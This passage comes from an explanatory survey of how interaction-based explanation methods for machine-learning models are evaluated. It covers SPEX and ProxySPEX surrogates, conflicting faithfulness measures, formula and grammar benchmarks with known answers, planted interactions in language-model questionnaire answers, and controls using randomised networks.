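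SPEX was tested on three tasks. DistilBERT judged film reviews, with words as features. Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, answered HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several articles, with sentences as features. The same model also answered DROP questions, which require counting, sorting or arithmetic on a passage, with words as features. For the two question-answering tasks, the output measured how likely the model was to give its original answer.

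The table gives the average R² on 10,000 random test masks per input. LIME is a widely used method that fits a weighted sum of single features. The "all pairs" column shows Faith-Banzhaf, which is similar to Faith-Shap but gives every mask the same weight.

| Task | Input length | SPEX | All pairs | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Reviews | 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
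| Reviews | 128–255 words | 0.82 | – | 0.63 |
| Reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | – | 0.59 |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | – | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| HotpotQA | 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | – | 0.53 |

SPEX predicted better than LIME in every row, which is good evidence that these models combine their inputs. Where it was feasible to include all pairs, pairs accounted for much of the improvement. On HotpotQA inputs of 32–63 sentences, the surrogate with all pairs did slightly better than SPEX. On the longer question-answering inputs, SPEX left more than a third of the variation unexplained.

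The perfect score in the first row is not a real test of prediction. An 11-word input has only 2,048 possible masks, far fewer than the 16,128 model calls, so most of the test masks had probably appeared in the fit. Longer inputs avoid this problem, but the masked texts are very unlike the original. A random mask of a 1,000-word review almost always keeps between 450 and 550 words, so the score measures how DistilBERT responds to reviews with about half their words missing. Removing two words from the complete review could have a quite different effect.

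A second experiment by Kang and colleagues tested inputs closer to the complete text. They used each surrogate to choose the most influential features, removed these from the original input and measured the change in output. On inputs too long for other interaction methods, removing the features SPEX chose changed the output more than removing those chosen by single-feature methods.

SHAP's R² fell from 0.62 on the shortest reviews to −17.31 on the longest. Shapley values must add up to the output for the complete text, which can make them poor at predicting the output when half the text is missing. In the cat model, each feature has a Shapley value of 1/3, so their sum predicts 2/3 for any two features, but the model returns 0. This gives an R² of −0.90, whereas the best single-feature terms reach 0.43.

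Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to investigate wrong answers to a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is moving away from the five people, so nobody needs to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. Using SPEX, they found that the two occurrences of "trolley" combined with "pulling" and "lever" to push the model towards the wrong answer. They suggest that the model may be overfitted to the original puzzle. This is plausible, but a good R² would not confirm it. Rewriting the puzzle with a different vehicle and a button would test it more directly.

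For Llama 3.2 3B, SPEX gave negative values to many words in the last sentence of the text, which says that pulling the lever may cause strain because "you haven't yet stretched". Removing that sentence in a follow-up test raised accuracy from 11.8% to 20.8%, although the sentence gives a reason for the correct answer.

### ProxySPEX

Tens of thousands of calls to a large model take a lot of compute. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number by using a pattern found in SPEX's results. When a combination had a large parity term, the smaller combinations within it usually did too. On reviews and captioned images, dropping one feature from such a combination gave a combination whose term was also among the largest more than 80% of the time.

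ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks and fits boosted decision trees to the outputs, because these are good at building large combinations from smaller ones. It then converts the trees exactly into parity terms. At each split on a feature, the average of the two branches gives the terms without that feature, and half their difference gives the terms with it. About 200 terms predicted almost as well as the full set.

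The tests used reviews and DROP passages of 256–512 words, HotpotQA inputs of 64–128 sentences, and captioned images with 60–85 features, counting both image and caption. For n features, Butler and colleagues drew between 2 and 8 times n·log₂(n) masks (768 to 3,072 for 64 features). They scored the surrogates on 1,000 test masks per input. On average, ProxySPEX's R² was about 15–25% higher than that of a surrogate with only single-feature terms. On reviews and captioned images, ProxySPEX matched SPEX with about a tenth of the model calls.

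The hierarchy that ProxySPEX uses may come partly from the Fourier form. The cat model needs only one joint term, but its parity terms for each feature and each pair are as large as the one for the triple. It would therefore show a perfect hierarchy even though its rule does not build on any smaller combination. The hierarchy still helps the trees find the terms, but it is weak evidence that a language model assembles large combinations from smaller ones.

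ProxySPEX also does badly when the pattern is absent. Butler and colleagues built functions from ten parity terms of five features each, with no smaller terms, and boosted trees fitted them poorly. An analyst can detect this from a low R² on test masks, and should not then trust the reported interactions.

### Comparing different kinds of explanation

Comparisons between interaction explanations and simpler ones give different results depending on the score used. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compares explanations that highlight single tokens (words or parts of words), pairs of tokens, or pairs of phrases. It covers 12 cases, which combine two older language models (BERT and BART), two tasks (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and checking a claim against evidence) and three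 ways of calculating importance.

Comprehensiveness measures how often the model's prediction changes when the highlighted tokens are removed. Single-token explanations did best on this score in 7 of the 12 cases and token pairs in the other 5. Sufficiency measures how often the prediction stays the same when only the highlighted tokens remain. Phrase pairs did best on this score in 7 cases and single tokens in 3. In 9 cases, phrase pairs were also the most useful for training a second model to reproduce the first model's predictions. Judging by comprehensiveness alone could therefore understate how faithful interaction explanations are.

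Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did not test the claimed interactions. To compare the three kinds of explanation fairly, Sun and colleagues turned each explanation into a list of tokens and kept the number of tokens equal. An explanation with an interaction between "not" and "bad" therefore receives the same score as one that lists the two words separately.

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (September 2026), Selbæk and Hammer judged explanations by how well they predict a model's output for new rows of data. From each explanation, they took one curve per feature, showing how the output changes with that feature's value. To predict the output for a new row, they read a value off each curve and added the values together, fitting only an overall level. For SHAP and LIME, they made each curve by averaging the scores of training rows with similar values of that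 feature.

Across 13 real datasets and four kinds of model, the average R² was 0.798 for SHAP, 0.713 for accumulated local effects, 0.702 for partial dependence and 0.540 for LIME. The order depends on correlations between features. Selbæk and Hammer proved that if the features are independent, adding up partial dependence curves gives the best possible prediction that leaves out interactions. In their artificial data with independent features, SHAP did slightly worse than partial dependence in all five designs. LIME's low score came largely from curves that were too flat, since fitting one multiplier per curve raised the score to 0.762.

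This method only adds up single-feature curves, so an explanation that describes an interaction correctly scores no higher for it. In one of the artificial designs, interactions produced three-quarters of the variation, so even perfect curves could explain only about a quarter. A low score can therefore mean that the explanation is poor or that the model relies heavily on interactions. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that surrogates with curves for pairs of features are the most obvious next step, but choosing which of the many pairs to include would require fitting again.

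They also describe a prediction test that looks reasonable but does not check the explanation. For a new row, the test would add up the SHAP values of each similar training row and average the sums. But a row's SHAP values always add up to the model's output for that row minus the average output. The test would therefore just average the model's outputs for similar rows, and invented SHAP values with the same sums would score equally well.

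A simple control is to damage an explanation on purpose and see whether its score falls. When Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the values along each curve, SHAP's R² fell from 0.798 to −0.416. They then tested five established measures on intact and damaged explanations. Infidelity, which compares the changes in output that an explanation predicts with those that occur when the input moves slightly, rated the intact explanation better than the shuffled one in only 35% of cases. Two measures of how concentrated the feature scores are on a few features also rated the damaged version better most of the time. Faithfulness correlation, which checks whether the output changes more when higher-scoring features are replaced, rated the intact explanation better in 98% of comparisons, and their own R² did so in 97%.

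### Why faithfulness scores disagree

Scores can still disagree when each one works as intended. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, trace these disagreements to three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They show that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

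This can happen in the earlier loan model that adds 2 points of risk if income is low, debt is high, or both. Suppose a missed payment adds 1 more point, so an applicant with all three problems scores 3. Explanation A gives 2 points to income, 0 to debt and 1 to the missed payment. Explanation B gives 0.9, 0.9 and 1.2. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness here use only the top reason from each explanation, which is income for A and the missed payment for B. Infidelity here is the average squared error over all eight ways of correcting none, some or all of the problems.

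| Measure | Explanation A | Explanation B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity (lower is better) | 1.00 | 0.52 | B |
| Sufficiency: points lost when only the top reason remains (lower is better) | 1 | 2 | A |
| Comprehensiveness: points lost when the top reason is removed (higher is better) | 0 | 1 | B |

Low income alone produces 2 of the 3 points, so A does better on sufficiency. Correcting the income changes nothing while the debt is still high, so A fails on comprehensiveness.

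Sufficiency and comprehensiveness rank the explanations differently here because income and debt interact. If the features' effects simply added up, the points lost by removing the named features and the points lost by keeping only those features would sum to the same total for every explanation, so the explanation that did better on one measure would also do better on the other. Opposite rankings therefore show that the model's effects do not add up this way, provided both measures use the same output and the same replacement values.

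R² on new masks involves the same three choices. It compares the model's outputs on random masks with the surrogate's predictions, squares the errors and averages them. Using masks that remove only a few features instead could change which of two surrogates scores higher, even with the same model and surrogates.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that no measure is correct for every purpose, because a list of important features can mean more than one thing. It could mean that the prediction depends on those features or that they are enough to produce it. The choice of measure should therefore depend on what people will use the explanation for. Even so, a measure should not score a shuffled curve above the original, because the shuffled curve gives the wrong effect for most values of the feature under any reading.

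Shanklin and colleagues' main example is the notice US lenders must send to explain their principal reasons for refusing credit. Official guidance says the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, but it does not require a particular method for choosing them. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile, using Shapley values to divide the difference in score among the factors, and naming the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that this amounts to using one particular faithfulness measure, which favours notices whose named factors tend to be among those replaced when the score falls most.

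For the applicant in the loan example, this procedure gives 1 point each to low income, high debt and the missed payment, if the reference profile has none of these problems. A notice limited to two reasons could name income and the missed payment. If the bank refuses scores of 2 or more, an applicant who corrected both would still be refused because of the debt. Naming all three would avoid this, but the applicant would still not learn that income and debt must both improve. The guidance does not require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice can leave this interaction out. But these notices are meant to help applicants see where they fell short. The bank could check whether a notice does that by correcting all the named factors together and seeing whether its model would approve the loan.

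## Checking methods on models whose combinations are known

Faithfulness scores measure how well an explanation matches a model's outputs. They cannot show whether a method has found the right combinations of features, because nobody knows which combinations an ordinary trained model uses. Researchers therefore also test methods on models whose combinations are known.

### Where the right answer comes from

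We can be most certain which features interact when the model is a formula. In f = x₁ + x₂ + 5x₃x₄, only x₃ and x₄ interact, so a method that reports an interaction between x₁ and x₂ is wrong.

Which features interact is slightly less certain in a transparent model. Its designers decide which terms it has, such as a curve for age and a joint term for income and debt, and training only sets the shape of each term. Anyone can then read off how much each term adds to a prediction. But a joint term may only add the separate effects of its two features, so including one does not prove that the features interact.

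The correct answer is least certain when the model is an ordinary network trained on a task that seems solvable only by a known rule. If the network makes no mistakes, researchers conclude that it has learned the rule. Jumelet and Zuidema call such a network a "grey box", in contrast to a "glass box" built by hand.

When a model is trained on data with a planted answer, that answer describes the data, but the model may rely on other features. *OpenXAI* (2022), which credits the point to Faber and colleagues, gives the example of a model that relies on features C and D although the labels in its dataset depend only on A and B. An explanation that names C and D is right about the model but would be marked wrong against the planted answer. *AttributionLab* (2023) raises the same objection to earlier tests on synthetic data. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable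 AI Methods* (2026) therefore takes its "ground truth" from the model's behaviour.

When a method disagrees with the planted answer, either the method or the model may be at fault. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, call this the blame problem, a term also used in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023). They avoid it by setting the weights of their networks by hand, so the correct answer doesn't depend on what a training procedure would have learned. In one network, the weight on a continuous feature such as salary depends on a category such as young or old. If the weight is 2 for the young and 5 for the old, raising the salary by 1 while switching the category from young to old gives a mixed difference of 3.

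### Formulas and transparent models

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, used both of the more certain designs. They tested five methods that give each feature one score: SHAP, LIME, partial dependence, MAPLE (which, like LIME, fits a linear model near the input) and SHAPR (a version of SHAP that respects correlations). They generated 2,000 formulas with different numbers of features, interactions and unused features, such as

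F(x) = x₁ + e^(x₄) + log(x₁x₄) + x₄/x₁.

Features multiplied together in a formula don't always interact. For positive values, log(x₁x₄) equals log x₁ + log x₄, so its mixed difference is zero. Only the last term makes x₁ and x₄ interact.

Single-feature scores don't include a separate score for an interaction, so Carmichael and Scheirer group the terms that share features and compare each group's total contribution with the total of its features' scores. For x₁x₂ + x₃ at the input (2, 3, 4), the product contributes 6 and x₃ contributes 4. Scores of 3, 3 and 4 match these totals perfectly, but so do scores of 6, 0 and 4, because the comparison doesn't test how a method divides credit within a group.

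The error of all five methods grew as the formulas gained more features, more interactions and higher-order interactions. LIME seemed to improve with more features only because it failed to explain many of the formulas, and those it did explain were mostly the simpler ones.

Carmichael and Scheirer then trained transparent models on real data about house prices, reoffending, home loans and handwritten digits. They measured error by cosine distance, which is 0 when a method's scores have the same proportions as the true contributions. Across seven combinations of data and model, the error ranged from 0.000 to 0.049 for SHAP, 0.062 to 0.949 for LIME, 0.278 to 0.821 for partial dependence and 0.270 to 0.962 for MAPLE.

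The comparison suits SHAP because, if a group of features shares no term with the rest, exact SHAP values with independent draws always add up to the group's contribution minus its average, and Carmichael and Scheirer add the average back before comparing. Any remaining error should come from approximating the values. LIME and MAPLE instead multiply a slope by the feature's value. For the term x² near x = 3, the slope is 6, so the product is 18, although the term contributes 9. The slope is correct, so part of the error measured for LIME and MAPLE comes from defining a contribution differently.

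Carmichael and Scheirer also used these models to examine the kind of prediction test described in the previous section. They checked whether methods whose scores added up closer to the model's output also had more accurate scores. The rank correlation between the two was 1.00 in one of the seven cases and 0.20 in another, so a method can predict a model's output well and still give inaccurate contributions.

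### The same method on a formula and on a fitted model

A benchmark that Oh published in August 2026 shows how much the methods' results change when a trained model replaces the formula. Oh first ran each method on eight formulas, including the one at the start of this section. He then drew 3,000 noisy rows of data from each formula, fitted three kinds of model to them, and ran the methods on those models.

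For a formula with k interacting pairs, the score is the share of a method's k highest-ranked pairs that interact in the formula. The table gives average scores over the seven formulas that contain interactions. H-squared produces one ranking for the whole model, while the other methods rank the pairs separately for each prediction.

| Method | Formula | Random forest | Boosted trees | Neural network |
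|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction values | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Oh's mixed differences | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| H-squared | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.15 |

The three methods look equally good on the formulas, but on the neural networks, H-squared almost always ranks the wrong pairs highest. When Oh averaged the other two methods' scores over many predictions, both ranked the true pairs first in every case, so the problem is with H-squared rather than the networks. The likely cause is that H-squared divides by the joint effect, which can make a fitted network's weak accidental interactions rank highest. This cannot happen on a formula, where unrelated pairs have an interaction of exactly zero.

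The causes of the smaller drops for the other methods are harder to identify. One of Oh's formulas has no interactions, and the methods correctly reported none when applied to the formula itself. The largest interaction they reported on random forests fitted to its data was 4–7% of the standard deviation of the output, compared with 1–2% on neural networks. Some of this is estimation error, but training also added interactions to the forests. The benchmark counts reports of these interactions as errors, even though the forests do contain them.

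A fitted model can also miss a planted interaction, in which case a correct method will not find it. Comparing the model with the known function before scoring any method can reveal this. In f = x₁ + x₂ + 5x₃x₄, moving x₃ and x₄ from 0.25 to 0.75 gives a mixed difference of 5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25. Computing the same difference from the fitted model's outputs at the four combinations of these x₃ and x₄ values shows how much of the 1.25 it has learned.

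### Networks trained on grammars

Jumelet and Zuidema wanted to test interaction methods on networks that had learned something closer to language, without giving up a known answer. Their procedure was as follows:

1. Generate strings of symbols that obey a grammar.
2. Make a corrupted version of each by changing a single symbol so that it breaks the rule.
3. Train a small network to tell the two kinds apart until it makes no mistakes, either on the training strings or on the 20% held back for testing.
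4. Calculate the interaction between every two symbols in a string, and check whether the symbols that the grammar links have the strongest ones.

The network was a one-layer LSTM. It read each string one symbol at a time and kept a running memory of 20 numbers. Transformers, the kind of network used in current language models, gave similar results.

In the simplest language, the first two symbols must be the same and the rest are random. The main test used two types of brackets, which must close in the right order, so "[()]" is well formed and "[(])" is not. The strings had up to 20 brackets, nested up to four deep, and the corrupted versions had one bracket changed to any other. An appendix adds a language of palindromes.

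The score is the average relative rank of each symbol's partner in the grammar, where a symbol's interactions with all the other symbols are ranked from 0 for the weakest to 1 for the strongest. In "[()]", if each outer bracket's partner ranks first and each inner bracket's partner ranks second of three, the ranks are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the score is 0.75. Random interactions score about 0.5. The score depends only on order, so a method can reach 1 while reporting strong interactions between symbols that are not partners.

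The first language shows why the baseline matters. Suppose a string starts with "aa" and the baseline with "bb". A network that follows the rule accepts both and rejects "ab" and "ba", so the mixed difference for the first two symbols is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. For any other pair of symbols it is 0. The Shapley interaction index, which averages such differences, scored 1.00 when the baselines were well-formed strings. Archipelago instead uses a single difference, which is 1 − 1 = 0 for the first two symbols. It scored 0.24 with these baselines, and 1.00 when the baselines were corrupted strings, for which the output is 0.

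The next table gives the results for brackets. "Matched" means the baseline replaces each bracket with the corresponding bracket of the other type, so "(" becomes "[".

| Method | Zeros | Matched | Well-formed strings | Corrupted strings | Conditional draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 0.555 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 0.895 | 0.989 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0.583 | 0.999 | 0.876 | 0.820 | 0.991 |
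| Group ablation | 0.684 | 1.000 | 0.916 | 0.884 | 0.956 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.591 | 0.837 | 0.723 | 0.665 | – |
| Archipelago | 0.466 | 0.528 | 0.250 | 0.554 | – |

The Shapley interaction index ranked every bracket's partner first with the matched baseline, but did little better than chance with zeros as the baseline. Partners stand out with the matched baseline because replacing both of them keeps the string well formed. In "()()", for example, replacing the first two brackets, which are partners, gives "[]()", which is still well formed, so their mixed difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. Replacing the two opening brackets gives "[)[)", which is not well formed, so their mixed difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.

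The value of 1 for the two opening brackets reflects a real interaction too, because breaking either pair makes the network reject the string. This may explain why Archipelago never scored above 0.554 on brackets. It first sorts features into separate groups whose members interact. If every bracket interacts with every other, they may all end up in one group, leaving no way to rank the partners.

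Group ablation, which measures how much replacing both symbols changes the output, also reached 1.000. It does not subtract the effects of replacing each symbol alone, so a method can get a perfect rank without isolating interactions.

Choosing the matched baseline required knowing in advance that the two types of bracket are interchangeable. Jumelet and Zuidema point out that it is unclear what the equivalent would be in ordinary language. Conditional draws don't require this knowledge and did almost as well, but these languages were small enough that the researchers could generate every string up to a certain length and pick those that fit. On palindromes, well-formed strings were a better baseline for the index than a matched one (1.000 against 0.933), and a baseline of zeros scored below chance (0.472).

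### What perfect accuracy leaves open

A network could classify every bracket string in the experiment correctly just by counting brackets, although Jumelet and Zuidema argue that perfect accuracy on these tasks requires relying on the rules of the grammar. A well-formed string has as many "(" as ")" and as many "[" as "]". Each corrupted string has only one changed bracket, which always makes at least one of these pairs of counts unequal. A network that only counted would also accept "([)]" and ")(", which are not well-formed, but a single change cannot produce such strings, so the experiment never tests them.

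The Shapley interaction index got a perfect score by always ranking the matching bracket first, which is evidence that the LSTM did more than count brackets. A network that only counted would still accept "()()" if its first and last brackets were changed to give "[)(]". The index would then find the same interaction between the first bracket and either closing bracket, so it could not always rank the matching one first. Testing the LSTM on strings such as "([)]" would have settled the question more directly, without relying on any of the methods under test.

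Perfect accuracy is even weaker evidence of how a network works inside. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers on brackets. The textbook way to check brackets is to keep a stack, a list of the brackets still open, and compare each closing bracket with the last one on the list. Earlier researchers had found attention patterns that looked like this, with each position attending mainly to the last open bracket. All the models shown in the 2023 paper reached at least 97% accuracy, but their attention patterns differed widely and mostly did not resemble a stack. Wen and colleagues also proved that a transformer can solve the task with attention spread evenly over all earlier positions, provided that matching brackets cancel out in its calculations.

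Two networks that work differently inside can have the same interactions between inputs, because a mixed difference depends only on outputs. But interaction methods run the network on many strings that are neither well formed nor one change away from being well formed. Networks that agree on all the training and test strings may disagree on these strings, and then their interactions differ too.

In tasks less tidy than brackets, networks often learn a substitute for the rule. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022) describes a BERT model that answered logic problems with high accuracy but did not learn to reason. Simple statistics of a problem revealed much of the answer. BERT relied on them, so it failed on problems with different statistics. According to the paper, such clues can be countless and very hard to remove from training data.

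*COCOLogic-V2* (2026) tests models on photographs labelled by logical rules. Models scored well overall because they could separate positive examples from easy negatives, but they failed on the hard negatives that test the rule itself. Even a model that passed those might not be using the rule, since it might recognise a "surf trip" by the presence of water.

### Why failures tell more than successes

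A wrong answer on a formula counts against a method, regardless of its results on other models. H-squared gave the right answer on a formula but later failed on the neural networks, so a right answer shows only that a method works for that formula.

On a trained network, a method's failure is clear when another method, or the same method with another setting, succeeds on the same network. The Shapley interaction index scored 0.555 on one LSTM when it replaced parts of the input strings with zeros, and 1.000 on the same LSTM with another setting, so the lower score cannot be due to what the LSTM had learned. The lower score does not mean that the index misreported the outputs, because it measured how the LSTM responds to strings partly replaced by zeros. The LSTM had never seen such strings, and its response to them is little evidence of how it handles brackets. An analyst who used zeros by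 default and reported the strongest interactions as the LSTM's grammar would have been wrong.

Success on a trained network is harder to interpret because the network may not have learned the rule the experimenter expects. If a network counts brackets but a method reports that it tracks nesting, the method would be scored as correct even though it misdescribes the network. This is the same mistake as judging an explanation by its plausibility, except that here the expectation comes from the grammar.

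Known answers can also reveal software errors. Lee and colleagues found a discrepancy in a popular library's implementation of one of the methods they tested. Without a known answer, such an error could be mistaken for ordinary disagreement between methods.

Testing a method on an additive formula is one of the simplest and most useful controls. The formula has no interactions, so every interaction the method reports is false, and researchers can measure the method's false-alarm rate before applying it to a model that matters.

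### From brackets to a language model

Jumelet and Zuidema then tried the methods on RoBERTa, a language model, after it had been trained further to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. They used sentences of up to 14 words. Nobody knows RoBERTa's rule, so they instead used a standard program's grammatical analysis, which links each word to the word it depends on, called its parent. They again scored the methods by average relative rank, with each word's parent as its partner.

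The table compares the same settings on both tasks. "Whole-string draws" replace all the missing symbols or words at once with a combination from real strings, regardless of which ones remain.

| Method and baseline | Brackets | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index, zeros | 0.555 | 0.746 |
| Shapley interaction index, whole-string draws | 0.923 | 0.696 |
| Group ablation, zeros | 0.684 | 0.702 |
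| Group ablation, whole-string draws | 0.938 | 0.491 |

The order reverses on RoBERTa. The bracket results would have led someone to choose group ablation with whole-string draws rather than zeros, but that combination scored no better than chance on RoBERTa. The two best settings on the brackets, the matched baseline and conditional draws, remain untested on RoBERTa, because the matched baseline has no counterpart in English and Jumelet and Zuidema left conditional draws to future work.

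They suggest that results on small formal languages may not predict results on language models, or that RoBERTa may depend less on grammatical structure than they expected. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right. The grammatical analysis describes English sentences, not RoBERTa, so a high score shows agreement with linguists, much as Archipelago's score for film reviews showed agreement with readers. The correlation between a sentence's score and RoBERTa's judgement of its acceptability was also weak, at 0.14.

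Jumelet and Zuidema call this the "Attribution Generalisation problem" and consider it a key open problem for explanation methods in general. They also caution against concluding from one comparison that results on small tasks can never predict results on large ones. Failures can reverse as well as successes, as zeros were among the worst baselines on brackets but among the best on RoBERTa. A failure on a small model shows that a setting isn't reliable everywhere, but the setting may still work on another model.

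Carmichael and Scheirer argue that a method that fails on their transparent models should not be expected to do well on ordinary networks, because ordinary networks have more interactions. This is a reasonable default, but more complex models are not always harder to explain. In their own results, the methods generally had more trouble with the simpler transparent models, which are made of smooth curves, than with those made of small networks.

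A method can also be tested by adding a known combination to the real model. A bank could take its own risk model and add 2 points to the score whenever income is low and debt is high. The mixed difference of a sum is the sum of the mixed differences, so the true mixed difference rises by exactly 2 when an applicant who meets both conditions is compared with a baseline that meets neither. A method whose result does not reflect this increase has failed on a model very close to the real one. Passing is weaker evidence, because a single added rule is simpler than most of what a network learns.

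### Planting interactions in real answers

In November 2026, Rahul and colleagues did something similar with the answers of language models, to test audits that look for combinations of identities that a model treats unusually. They wrote 10,000 short descriptions of fictional Indian people with six attributes: gender, age, sexual orientation, social class, caste and religion. Language models rated each person on 82 questionnaire items about personality, anxiety and depression.

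Rahul and colleagues made data without interactions by rebuilding each answer from averages. To the overall mean they added the average shift for each of the person's six attributes, then the remainder of the real answer with a random sign. The random signs cancel any consistent push from a combination of attributes, while the separate effects and the amount of noise stay the same. They then planted interactions of known size by shifting the answers of everyone with a chosen combination.

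The standard rule, which compares a combination with each identity alone, misses many of the planted interactions as well as raising false alarms. When Rahul and colleagues replaced its significance test with one that keeps the separate effects, the false alarms fell to 0.03 per dataset, but the rule found only 32% of the planted interactions. Their own method, the comparison with the sum, found 84%.

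Each person had nine personality and mood scores, and the repaired rule missed more of the interactions that pushed these scores in a different direction from the two separate effects. For planted interactions of 0.8 standard deviations, it found 93% of those that pushed the scores further in the direction of the separate effects and 35% of those at a right angle to it. The new method found 90% and 97%, respectively.

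The 84% comes from a test that favoured the new method, because the planted pattern copied combinations of gender and sexual orientation that the method had already flagged in real answers. Rahul and colleagues say this is not a fair comparison. When they planted the whole interaction in one questionnaire item, the new method found 53%, while a method that tests each item separately found 97%. But about half of the item-by-item method's flags were false, compared with 2% for the new method. Which method looks best therefore depends on which pattern is planted.

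This design keeps the noise and the separate effects of real language models, which formulas and brackets lack. But the interactions are in a table of answers rather than in a language model, so the benchmark tests a statistical procedure and doesn't show how a model arrives at its answers. To check the real findings, Rahul and colleagues changed two attributes of the same fictional person, separately and together, and ran the models again. Changing the person from a man to a transgender person and from heterosexual to queer reproduced the interaction between gender and orientation in all 13 open models. This interaction was about five times as large as that of a control pair, small changes in age and class that they did not expect to interact.

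The direct test also found an interaction between caste and class that the validated method could not have found. The figures for planted interactions cover only the 738 combinations with at least 50 people each, which leaves out 47 combinations of caste and class. When Rahul and colleagues changed Brahmin to Dalit and rich to poor working class, the interaction was larger than the control pair's in 12 of the 13 models.

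## Separating learned combinations from chance and training noise

Fifty features form 1,225 pairs. If no features interacted and an analyst tested each pair at the usual 5% level, about 61 pairs would still appear to interact by chance. In the same test, about 980 of the 19,600 triples would too. A subject expert could probably explain most of these false positives, so asking whether a combination makes sense would not remove them.

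Using more background rows reduces the sampling error of a measured interaction, but it doesn't remove the weak interactions that a model learns between nearly every pair of features by fitting noise in its training data. With enough rows, nearly all of these interactions differ significantly from zero. An analyst therefore has to decide what a chance result would look like before testing 1,225 pairs.

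### Correcting for the number of tests

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no interaction. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) describes two common ways to handle many tests at once. One limits the chance of reporting even a single false result. Its simplest version divides a 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 1,225 pairs needs a p-value below about 0.00004. Many real but weak interactions would fail this test.

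Another approach controls the false discovery rate, the share of reported results that are false, averaged over repeated use of the method. At a rate of 5%, a method that reports 20 pairs each time includes about one false pair on average. If no pair interacts, every reported pair is false, and the rate is the chance of reporting any pair at all.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/1,225, and reports the first k pairs. Its guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or positively related, which may not hold when they all use the same model and rows. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version allows any relation between the tests, but it divides each threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,225, or about 7.7, which makes it stricter.

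Both procedures need valid p-values. Friedman and Popescu proposed fitting a purely additive model, generating new outcomes from it, and retraining the original kind of model on those outcomes. Repeating this many times shows how large an interaction score becomes when features have main effects but do not interact.

The drawback is that the procedure needs many retrainings, because the smallest possible p-value after B retrainings is 1/(B + 1). Gao and Sun calculate that keeping three of 1,225 pairs under the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction would take about 63,000 retrainings, or five days on their graphics processor. With 100 retrainings, the procedure reported no pairs in their experiments. When they estimated smaller p-values by assuming a normal distribution, it reported about 74 pairs on data with three true interactions. Much of this excess came from using H-squared, which can be large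 even when an interaction is negligible.

### Untrained networks as a control

Comparing the trained network with one of the same design whose weights are still random takes less computation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time, which did not correct for multiple tests, found brain regions that seemed to respond. An untrained network can serve as a similar check because it has learned nothing.

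Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this control to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. Sparse autoencoders are networks trained to represent a model's internal activity as a sum of a few features from a large set. In many settings, features from language models with random weights got automatic interpretability scores similar to those of features from trained models. A high score alone is therefore not evidence that training produced the features.

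The salmon paper turns the control into a test. The analyst applies the same method to B randomised networks and calculates

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1).

With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a test of a single claim can be cheap.

The paper tried this on probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a network's internal activity. At every layer of BERT, a probe predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing. But no probe did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 randomised copies of BERT.

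Another of its experiments shows why the choice of what to randomise matters. Probes on a small language model predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The model's initial representations of the words already accounted for about 45% of the variation. With these representations kept and the later layers randomised, the figure fell to about 38% by the last layer, whereas the trained layers improved slightly on the initial representations. Comparing the trained layers with guessing would have credited them with information already present in the initial representations.

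*The Dead Salmons* argues that researchers should test an explanation against stated alternatives. A model with random weights can show whether training made a difference, while shuffled outcome labels show what the procedure finds when there is nothing to learn. Neither is ideal for testing a claim that income and debt interact, because both also remove the main effects, so a method that mistakes two strong main effects for an interaction could pass. Outcomes generated from an additive model are a better alternative, since they keep the main effects and remove only the interaction.

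The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. A first search through 1,225 pairs could count as exploration if the analyst then uses other data to test the pairs it finds.

### Untrained networks combine features too

A method that reports interactions in an untrained network may be right. Suppose the network computes ReLU(0.7x₁ + 0.4x₂), where the weights are random. When both features change from −1 to 1, the mixed difference is 1.1 − 0.3 − 0 + 0 = 0.8. Reporting this interaction is faithful because the network combines the two features, even though it has learned nothing.

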